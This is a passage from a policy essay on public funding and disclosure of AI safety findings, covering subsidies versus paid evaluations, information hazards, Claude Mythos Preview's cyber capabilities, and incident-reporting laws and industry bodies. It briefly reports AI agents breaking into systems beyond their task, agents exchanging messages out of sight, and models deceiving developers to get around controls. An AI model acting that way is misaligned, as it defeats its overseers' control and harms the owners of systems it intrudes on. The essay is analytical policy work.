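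Hart's comparison between energy and aircraft helps explain frontier developers' willingness to train new models. An electricity company can usually survive without a new kind of power plant, because customers buy the same electricity either way. Aircraft makers have staked their companies on new aircraft because a manufacturer that stops innovating may go out of business. Frontier developers are much more like aircraft makers. They don't underinvest in training their next model, though they might still underinvest in some kinds of research.

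AI developers also race to go first, whereas the theory predicts that companies will wait. An oil company can let its neighbour drill first because its lease protects its own oil until the lease expires. If both companies could drain the same reservoir, each would hurry to drill first. AI developers have no such protection for their future customers, and the leader may earn enough to pay for its next model before rivals catch up. Some companies do wait and follow. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download lag the best closed models by three to more than six months. But the prospect of imitators has not stopped the leaders from going first.

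The lessons of a training run reach others unevenly. Every competitor can see a new model's abilities as soon as customers can use it, and merely showing that something is possible can cause harm. Records of what went wrong during training stay inside the company unless it chooses to publish them. A subsidy without conditions would therefore spread knowledge about capability more readily than about safety. Energy agencies have required companies by contract to share what they learned, but a government could attach similar terms to a much smaller payment.

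It is harder to settle whether the technology is worth having. Clean power stations replace dirty ones, so their neighbours benefit even if they never buy the electricity. A stronger AI model may also bring large benefits, but people outside the company bear part of its risk. If a subsidy gets the model built sooner, safety researchers have less time to prepare. Someone who expects great benefits from faster progress could reasonably accept that, but this is a reason to subsidize AI in general, not to buy safety knowledge.

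Finally, it is unclear when support would end. After building the first few plants of a new type, builders know how to make the next one at lower cost, but a frontier run is by definition the first of its kind, and each costs more than the last. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. If the public paid 10% of the cost of one such run each year, it would spend $50 million in 2025, $110 million in 2026, $280 million in 2027 and $660 million in 2028.

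### Paying for the run or for the measurements

Once a company has decided to drill an oil well, a geologist can ask for rock samples at a small fraction of the well's cost. A training run offers a similar opportunity. The developer could save more copies of the model during training, test each for deception or tampering with the checks on it, and let outside researchers repeat the tests. Without public funding it might not do so, since the extra copies and staff cost money and the findings may mainly help other people.

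Here companies do have a reason to wait for each other, as in Project A. Hart describes another reason to avoid such work. American clean-air law bases some standards on the best pollution control that someone has adequately demonstrated, so a standard stays weaker if nobody demonstrates a better method. In the 1960s, American carmakers colluded to hold back emissions controls. An AI developer might similarly prefer not to prove that an expensive safeguard works at full scale, in case a regulator then requires it.

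The opportunity to learn from a training run can also disappear. A developer may delete copies of the model, or lose evidence while repairing a system, as OpenAI lost its agents' first messages. Researchers who receive funding a year after a run may have little left to study.

Consider a developer planning a run that costs $500 million. A government could pay 10% of that, or pay the full $10 million cost of extra evaluations whose results the developer must publish. The comparison below rests on invented but plausible inputs:

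- The developer would almost certainly go ahead anyway. There is a 2% chance that the $50 million makes the difference, which means the run was worth between $450 million and $500 million to the developer, or $475 million on average.
- The developer would not otherwise have done 60% of the extra evaluations.
- Either option could produce safety findings worth $40 million to outsiders. This is generous to the run, which includes no extra tests.
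- As in earlier examples, developers offset 30% of the safety gain by moving faster, and each dollar of tax costs society an extra 30 cents.

| | 10% of the run | Extra evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Public payment | $50M | $10M |
| Expected gain to outsiders | 0.02 × 0.7 × $40M = $0.6M | 0.6 × 0.7 × $40M = $16.8M |
| Expected net cost of work that would not otherwise happen | 0.02 × $25M = $0.5M | 0.6 × $10M = $6M |
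| Cost of raising the tax | $15M | $3M |
| Net result for society | −$14.9M | +$7.8M |

As before, a payment that is only a transfer doesn't count as a loss. Taxpayers may still object, because in 98 of 100 cases they would give a company $50 million for something it was going to do anyway.

The difference comes mainly from the 2%. For the subsidy to break even, the run would have to bring outsiders $775 million in benefits after any offset, which is more than the run costs. If investors lost interest and the subsidy was certain to decide whether the run went ahead, the figure would drop to $40 million. A collapse in private funding would therefore restore much of the case for demonstration projects, provided the model was still worth having.

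The evaluations are worth paying for as long as the developer would have skipped at least 17% of them without the funding. But this depends on the developer publishing its findings. If it kept them to itself and outsiders gained nothing, society would lose $9 million.

Hart recommends that the public and the company each pay roughly in proportion to what they gain. By that rule, the developer and its investors should pay for a training run, since they receive most of the financial return. Extra measurements that mainly benefit outsiders can justify a much larger public share, sometimes the whole cost.

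### Publicly owned and academic runs

The best reply to this argument is that when outsiders measure a private run, the company still decides what to save, who gets access and how to describe the result. A university or public laboratory that trained its own model could release the training data, the logs, the failed attempts and every saved copy. Researchers could then study questions that the run's designers had not thought of. No frontier developer publishes anything like this for its best models, and a grant for evaluations would not change that.

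Cost is the main difficulty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that frontier runs would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which no academic group could raise. On later projections by Abecassis and colleagues, one leading run a year from 2025 to 2028 would cost $11 billion in total, excluding the research needed to stay at the frontier. The leading cluster in 2028 is projected to cost $20.6 billion, far more than any one run. For the price of the 2028 run alone, a government could buy 660 sets of evaluations at $10 million each.

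There would not be 660 useful sets to buy, and a public model would have other uses that could repay part of its cost. Governments could also share the cost. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership among countries other than the United States and China, drawing on more than €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing. They point out that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to frontier performance while spending less. In October 2025, though, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000.

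Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. Abecassis and colleagues want to protect countries from depending on foreign AI, and Belfield wants to make frontier development safer and harder to misuse. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that would concentrate training in high-security facilities. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to oppose releasing models that become dangerous enough. A public laboratory with such a model would probably face the same pressure, and would then keep many of the secrets its supporters hoped to avoid.

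A public frontier project could also add another competitor to the race. It might instead slow the race if existing projects joined it, as Belfield eventually intends, but that would reorganize the whole industry. Whether that is a good idea depends far more on who should control advanced AI than on the value of published safety research.

A smaller public run is easier to defend, because a model some distance behind the frontier would cost much less and publishing everything about it would carry less risk. It could help researchers explain how training produces unwanted behaviour and develop tests. A funder should first check what researchers can learn from the training checkpoints that DeepSeek already publishes. The public run would be most useful if it supplied what those checkpoints lack, such as the full training data and a record of what went wrong. Researchers would still need access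 to a private frontier model to find out whether the results hold there.

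## Handling findings about dangerous capabilities

The earlier examples mostly treated publication as good for society, even when it disadvantaged the developer. Publishing findings about dangerous capabilities can instead have harmful spillovers, because some readers want to do harm. If a developer announces that its model can break into company networks, the people who run those networks learn that they need better defences, but criminals also learn that such a model exists and is worth copying.

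Samuelson's condition still works if the sum includes losses. Suppose a full report on the capability saves 1,000 hospitals $20,000 each, or $20 million altogether, but also lets criminals do an extra $50 million of damage. Publishing it leaves society $30 million worse off. A version without the technique might save the hospitals $15 million and add only $2 million of damage, for a net gain of $13 million. The developer bears almost none of the damage in either case. Companies can therefore disclose too much as well as too little, and a government that paid for every release could make excessive disclosure worse.

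### The fact, the level and the method

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper's categories help separate what a developer knows about a dangerous capability into the fact that it exists, the level the model has reached, and the method.

The bare fact that a dangerous capability is possible is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Physicists who heard only that fission could power a bomb had much of the guidance they needed, because they could work out the details. Merely demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it, since they no longer risk spending years on something that can't be done.

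The method for producing a dangerous capability is a data hazard, like the blueprint for a nuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The parameters of a dangerous model are also a data hazard, because anyone who has them can use the capability without understanding how the developer produced it.

Bostrom has no separate category for the level of capability a model reaches, but a test score is closest to what he calls an attention hazard. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options and doesn't know which is most promising. A high score in one field narrows the search, even if every fact behind it is already public. Bostrom points out that defenders create the same problem when they discuss their worst weaknesses in public.

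Clumsy secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom catalogues these harms without estimating how common they are, and he thinks the best response to many information hazards is to carry on as if they did not exist.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

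Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced it on 7 April without a general release. The company disclosed the capability immediately but was much more selective about what else it released.

| What Anthropic disclosed in 2026 | Who could see or use it | When |
|---|---|---|
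| The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser | Everyone | 7 April |
| Technical details of some flaws that already had fixes | Everyone | 7 April |
| Details of many other flaws | The public got only a cryptographic hash until a fix was in place | From 7 April |
| The model itself | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations | 7 April, and several weeks earlier for many partners |
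| The model itself | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Announced 2 June |
| Its most capable models with fewer restrictions on cyber work | Security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers | From 6 October |

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the string, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. When Anthropic reveals a flaw, anyone can check that the description matches the hash it published earlier.

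Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The credits probably cost the company less than $100 million, since it sets the price of its own model, but this was still a large defensive programme that began without public money. Anthropic had also been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

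The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own tests, which provided independent evidence of the level reached. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

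AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, and two versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also finished a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had finished that network before.

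No one was defending either network, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The simulated attacks also began with the model already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Network owners can act on that conclusion, and the scores behind it would be of little use to someone planning a particular attack.

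### How soon others catch up

Keeping a method secret only helps until somebody else discovers it. For closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, this happened within 16 days of Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. But OpenAI can monitor its customers and block those who misuse the model.

Nobody has that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and modify its parameters and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in July 2026. The gap was 6 to 10 months in 2025.

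GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on The Last Ones. CAISI, the US government's testing centre (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), judged it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. The range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek's model, which was five months behind on short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model that was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier. DeepSeek's model was much cheaper, though, at an estimated $1.19 for a full-length attempt, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and about $85 for the two Claude models AISI used as a comparison.

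Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind in general ability since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. The estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show whether the gap has widened since July.

These delays also depend on what counts as catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in July, whose developer planned to make the parameters public within days. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it reached only step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. On a separate test of 41 known browser flaws,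 Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average.

AISI warns that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months for open models does not predict when they will match Mythos Preview, because that model was an unusually large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models kept following the old trend 4 to 7 months behind, they would match it 11 to 14 months after April 2026, or between March and June 2027. This rough calculation fits reasonably well with Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic said in June that it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

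### How disclosure changes the time people are exposed

Whether disclosure helps depends on who uses the time better, attackers or defenders. People are exposed from the month attackers gain the capability until the month a defence is ready, so

months of exposure = month the defence is ready − month attackers gain the capability

or zero if the defence is ready first. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates for any real model.

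Suppose a developer discovers a dangerous capability at month 0, and defenders need six months to prepare for it. If the developer says nothing, attackers gain the capability at month 12 and defenders start work only then, so people are exposed for six months. If the developer discloses only that the capability exists, attackers try harder and succeed at month 9, but defenders have been ready since month 6 and nobody is exposed. If it also publishes the method, attackers succeed at month 2 and people are exposed for four months, until defenders are ready.

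The table repeats the calculation for a defence that takes 14 months and for a capability with no defence. The last row assumes that the developer tells only defenders and that nothing leaks.

| What the developer does at month 0 | Attackers succeed | Exposure, 6-month defence | Exposure, 14-month defence | No defence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Month 12 | 6 months | 14 months | Harm starts at month 12 |
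| Discloses the bare fact | Month 9 | None | 5 months | Harm starts at month 9 |
| Publishes the method | Month 2 | 4 months | 12 months | Harm starts at month 2 |
| Tells defenders in confidence | Month 12 | None | 2 months | Harm starts at month 12 |

Silence does badly here because defenders don't start work until the attacks begin. If they would have started on their own at month 6, silence would lead to no exposure with the 6-month defence and eight months of exposure with the 14-month one. Publishing the method would then be worse than silence in both cases, while disclosing the bare fact would still be at least as good as silence.

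If there is no defence, disclosure only brings the harm forward, by three months for the bare fact and ten for the method. Often nobody knows in advance whether a defence is possible. With a 6-month defence, disclosing the fact saves six months of exposure if the defence works and adds three months of harm if it doesn't, so disclosure is worthwhile if the chance of a working defence is above one-third. With a 14-month defence, disclosing the fact saves nine months if the defence works, so the chance only has to be above one-quarter.

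Telling defenders in confidence looks best in the table, but the secret may leak. If a leak gave attackers the method immediately, exposure with the 14-month defence would be 12 months instead of two. Publishing the bare fact and keeping the method secret would be safer if the chance of such a leak were above 30%. Confidential warnings also miss people. If a warning reached only half of the organisations at risk, the others would start late and average exposure would be eight months, compared with five if everyone had heard the bare fact.

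Combining a public warning with confidential details lets everyone start preparing and gives the people who write the fixes the information they need. Anthropic did roughly this in April.

### What to publish, share in confidence or keep back

The example suggests that, for each kind of finding, the developer should ask whether a defence can be ready before attackers succeed and who needs the information to build that defence.

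| Finding | If defenders can do something useful | If no defence is in sight |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fact | Publish, early enough for defenders to act | Tell governments and other developers in confidence, unless people already widely know it |
| Level reached | Publish scores and the limits of the test | Share in confidence |
| Method | Share with those who can fix the problem, and publish once the fix is widely installed | Restrict to the few people looking for a defence |
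| Access to the model | Give to vetted defenders first | Keep inside the developer and government test laboratories |

Findings about cyberattacks more often belong in the middle column. A software company can copy a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, and a published attack method is much less dangerous once people have installed the patch. Defenders can also use the capability themselves by running the same model on their own code before anyone else does.

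Patching still takes people and time. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic reported that verifying, disclosing and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Publishing another thousand would not have made anyone safer if nobody was free to fix them. Some organisations also patch much more slowly than others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, expects the systems that stop one attack to stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, thinks Delangue overstates this, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

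Findings about biological threats are harder to handle because people can't be patched like software. A new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered, and people may refuse it. A dangerous genetic sequence also stays dangerous after publication. Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, while machines for making DNA were getting better and easier to obtain. Some defences don't depend on the particular threat, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. A general warning can support these defences without identifying a pathogen.

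In biology, a developer can often disclose that its model may give meaningful help, and describe the safeguards it has added, while keeping the test questions, answers and exact gaps in the model's knowledge confidential. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 could explain why without showing anyone how to get such help. Companies have also begun to limit access. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarizes a TIME article about restrictions on GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos over biological and cyber risks. The article also discusses who should govern access. So far, companies have mostly made decisions about access themselves.

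A public funder therefore shouldn't attach the same publication condition to every grant. Project A needed compulsory publication because its findings were worthless to others if the developer kept them secret. But requiring a developer to publish the method behind a biological threat would use public money to increase the public's risk.

### When governments paid for dangerous pathogens

Governments have faced this problem before in research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund both projects.

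A federal advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Those details were to be shared in confidence, but nobody had a system for doing so, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that one would be hard to build quickly. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and both teams published that year. A funder who expects dangerous results should therefore set up a confidential channel before the research starts.

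In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Privately funded work could legally continue.

In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review framework. Before the department funded a project that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question as well, and whether the researchers would communicate the results responsibly. The department reviewed only a few projects. Critics objected that it kept the reviewers' names and reasoning confidential, so the public could not judge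 the decisions.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible) in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended such federally funded research elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

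Supporters of the research argue that viruses undergo the same changes in nature, without any precautions. If scientists know which changes let a virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in wild birds and start on vaccines sooner. Studying only the parts of a virus may also leave some questions about how the whole virus spreads unanswered. Supporters add that broad pauses stop useful public health work along with the risky experiments, because it is hard to write a definition that separates them.

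Opponents reply that a single escape could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk. They also doubt the practical benefit, because different mutations can produce the same trait and few countries monitor animal viruses well enough to use the findings. They would rather fund work on individual proteins, weakened strains or viruses already circulating.

The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby multiplied the small chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths it would cause, and estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was low enough to make the risk negligible. He argued that Lipsitch and Inglesby had relied on accident records from laboratories with weaker precautions.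 When estimates differ this much, a reviewer who demands a safer alternative has a stronger case than one who claims to have calculated the net benefit.

### Paying to create a capability in order to study it

Withholding money gave governments real influence over virology because many laboratories depended on their grants. Frontier developers don't depend on them, so if a government refused to fund dangerous AI research, companies would still train models that turned out to have dangerous capabilities. The refusal would prevent only the work that depends on public money, so the funder needs to consider what that work would add.

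Testing a model that already exists usually adds little danger. Many cyber tests use flaws that have already been fixed, including a set of 1,507 that Epoch AI describes, so even a perfect score gives nobody a new way into an up-to-date system. Biological tests can ask about harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. Testers still have to contain the model. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a cyber test, is the closest AI has come to a laboratory escape.

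A researcher might create a dangerous capability to find out the worst that a model could do, either by training it on specialist material or by removing its safeguards and adding better tools. The result could show how much help an attacker might get in a year's time, but it would also be worth stealing. Based on the exposure table, this might be worthwhile if a defence exists but takes a long time to build, because an early look at the capability gives defenders a head start. If no defence exists, the head start achieves nothing and a theft brings the harm forward. The argument for creating a capability early is therefore much stronger for software flaws than for biological weapons.

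Bostrom adds a warning from military research. If a country is already far ahead but cannot keep its secrets for more than about one generation of weapons, inventing the next generation sooner does not increase its lead for long and only moves both sides faster towards more destructive weapons. A government that paid to push a model's dangerous abilities beyond those of any existing system might have a similar effect, particularly when open models are only months behind.

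Smaller studies can replace more of this work than one might expect. Researchers can plant bad behaviour in small models, as in the steering-vector experiment, and check whether tests detect it. They can use open-weight models to study cyber abilities that were at the frontier about six months ago, without creating new capabilities. They can also measure how quickly organisations install fixes, which doesn't require a dangerous model.

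The frontier model itself still needs repeated testing. AISI got considerably better results from a later version of Mythos Preview, so a test may be out of date within weeks. Its tests also suggest that performance would keep improving with more computing power than AISI allowed, and testing a small model can't show where that improvement stops.

The state should normally pay to measure dangerous capabilities that developers have already produced, and only rarely to produce new ones. An exception needs a specific defence that depends on the result, good evidence that others will reach the capability soon anyway, and no safer experiment that would answer the question. Someone other than the applicants should judge these points before the work begins. (How to pay government testers and keep them independent is a separate problem.)

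### When hazard becomes an excuse

Developers could also use these rules to hide findings that are merely embarrassing or valuable, as they can with redactions. Bostrom acknowledges that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders naturally come to believe that secrecy is necessary. Kantrowitz thought openness would make a country stronger even in purely military terms, at least in peacetime.

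Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe Mythos Preview as dangerous. The description advertised the model's ability, and the launch partners included large companies that could later become paying users. Some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and its release had caused no catastrophe.

Epoch AI checked the claim against public evidence. It found a clear advance in exploiting known flaws. It also found that some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The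 maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's caution was reasonable, although part of its claim remains unproven. Willison (2026) reached a similar view about the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. His support carries some weight because he is an independent software developer, but he had to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

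Separating the fact, the level and the method of a finding makes it harder to use danger as an excuse for withholding all three. A developer cannot justify hiding a failed test by calling the method dangerous, or removing the rest of a report because one paragraph contains a biological hazard. The developer should have to state what harm each omission is meant to prevent and set a date for reconsidering it, which would give an outside reviewer something specific to check.

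Developers could also publish a hash of each finding. They could not then change a finding without detection, and outsiders could count how many findings remain unrevealed. That count would provide some of the data missing from estimates of how much developers withhold. But a hash doesn't prove that a finding is accurate or that secrecy was justified, and a developer can leave findings off the published list. An outside reviewer would therefore still need to compare the list with the developer's internal records.

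## Getting the knowledge by rule or by pooling

A government doesn't have to buy knowledge that it can require a company to release. If Project B's results already existed, the government could require their publication instead of paying $15 million, and the only costs would be writing up the results and enforcing the rule. Companies can also exchange findings at little public expense. A funder should therefore find out what is already released through rules and exchanges, and pay only for the rest.

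### What the laws make developers disclose

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the role outside evaluators played.

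Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

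New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), which singles out Illinois for this among the state laws on transparency and incident reporting. The law firm also mentions new California laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

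The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish shortened versions only where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive material.

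| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Deadline for incident reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework, summaries of risk assessments for new models, and an anonymised annual summary of incidents from 2027 | Incident reports and risks from internal use | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Risk framework | Incident reports | 72 hours | January 2027 |
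| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of training data, and sometimes shortened safety documents | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The middle columns show the main weakness of these laws as a source of shared knowledge. The public mostly gets frameworks and summaries, which several leading developers were already publishing. Incident records are more useful to other developers, but they go to officials, so a rival that runs similar agents learns from them only if the agency passes on a warning.

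The definitions are also narrow. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal hurt nobody, so it might not have qualified. If it had, the 15-day reporting period would have started when OpenAI discovered the break-in, up to 55 days after it happened.

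The United States has no lasting federal equivalent. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report to the government any training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their red-team tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act that would include outside evaluations and internal risk management. Until Congress passes a law, a federal funder can't assume that a disclosure rule will outlast the president who made it.

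### Sending findings to the people who can use them

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send different information to different recipients, as an alternative to publishing it or reporting it confidentially to a regulator. Governments would receive almost everything, including descriptions of upcoming training runs, their data and their reward functions. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, but not about how to build the model.

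The proposal includes near misses, which matter because they reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit partnership, had more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covered only harm that had occurred. A near miss inside a company, such as OpenAI's discovery of agents exchanging messages in May 2026, wouldn't have appeared there.

To prevent free-riding, the pool would share reports only with developers that contribute. This works best when members' findings are similarly valuable. Suppose sharing its findings would cost the leading developer $15 million in competitive advantage. It would join if its rivals' findings were worth $20 million to it, but not if they were worth $5 million. The developer with the most valuable findings may therefore have the least reason to join. Members could also contribute trivial findings and withhold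 important ones, so the pool would need a minimum standard for contributions.

The line between the two kinds of information is also hard to draw. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a capability, so it is unclear whether rivals should see it. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, and their design protects developers' commercial secrets from competitors. But developers would still give governments a great deal of information, including the industry's most valuable secrets. The government offices that receive it would need strong security to protect it and technical staff to understand it.

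The Frontier Model Forum already runs a simpler exchange. In March 2025, it announced that all its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum said members had used the exchange, which is some evidence that it works, but outsiders cannot tell how many warnings they shared or whether anyone changed a training run as a result. Members also can't share what they have failed to recognise. OpenAI, for example, had no warning to send because its leaders didn't understand the significance of the warning signs in May.

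The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to do new work. Four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists launched it in October 2023 with just over $10 million. That is about the cost of one round of testing in Project A, or 2% of the projected $0.5 billion cost of the leading training run in 2025. The fund shows that competitors will pool money for research, but the amount is tiny for an industry that could benefit from shared research worth many times more.

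### The planned standards body and the White House Accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

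The planned standards authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The current plan is weaker than FINRA. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. The three AI companies are going ahead without government oversight, and no law would make their competitors join.

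李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

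SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what the companies' voluntary safety promises require and accredit independent auditors. The incident rules could improve disclosure if they make companies report to each other or to the public, but the plan doesn't yet settle who would see the reports. The plan also leaves open whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concerns within the industry that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to test increasingly complex models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation.

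The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but weaker. The single page commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example for hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
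- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

None of these requires a company to publish what it finds. The auditor's report goes to the board, where it may improve decisions, but other developers learn nothing from it. The Accord is also voluntary, and suggests only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". It could still help later, because a disclosure law is more useful when companies have good records to disclose.

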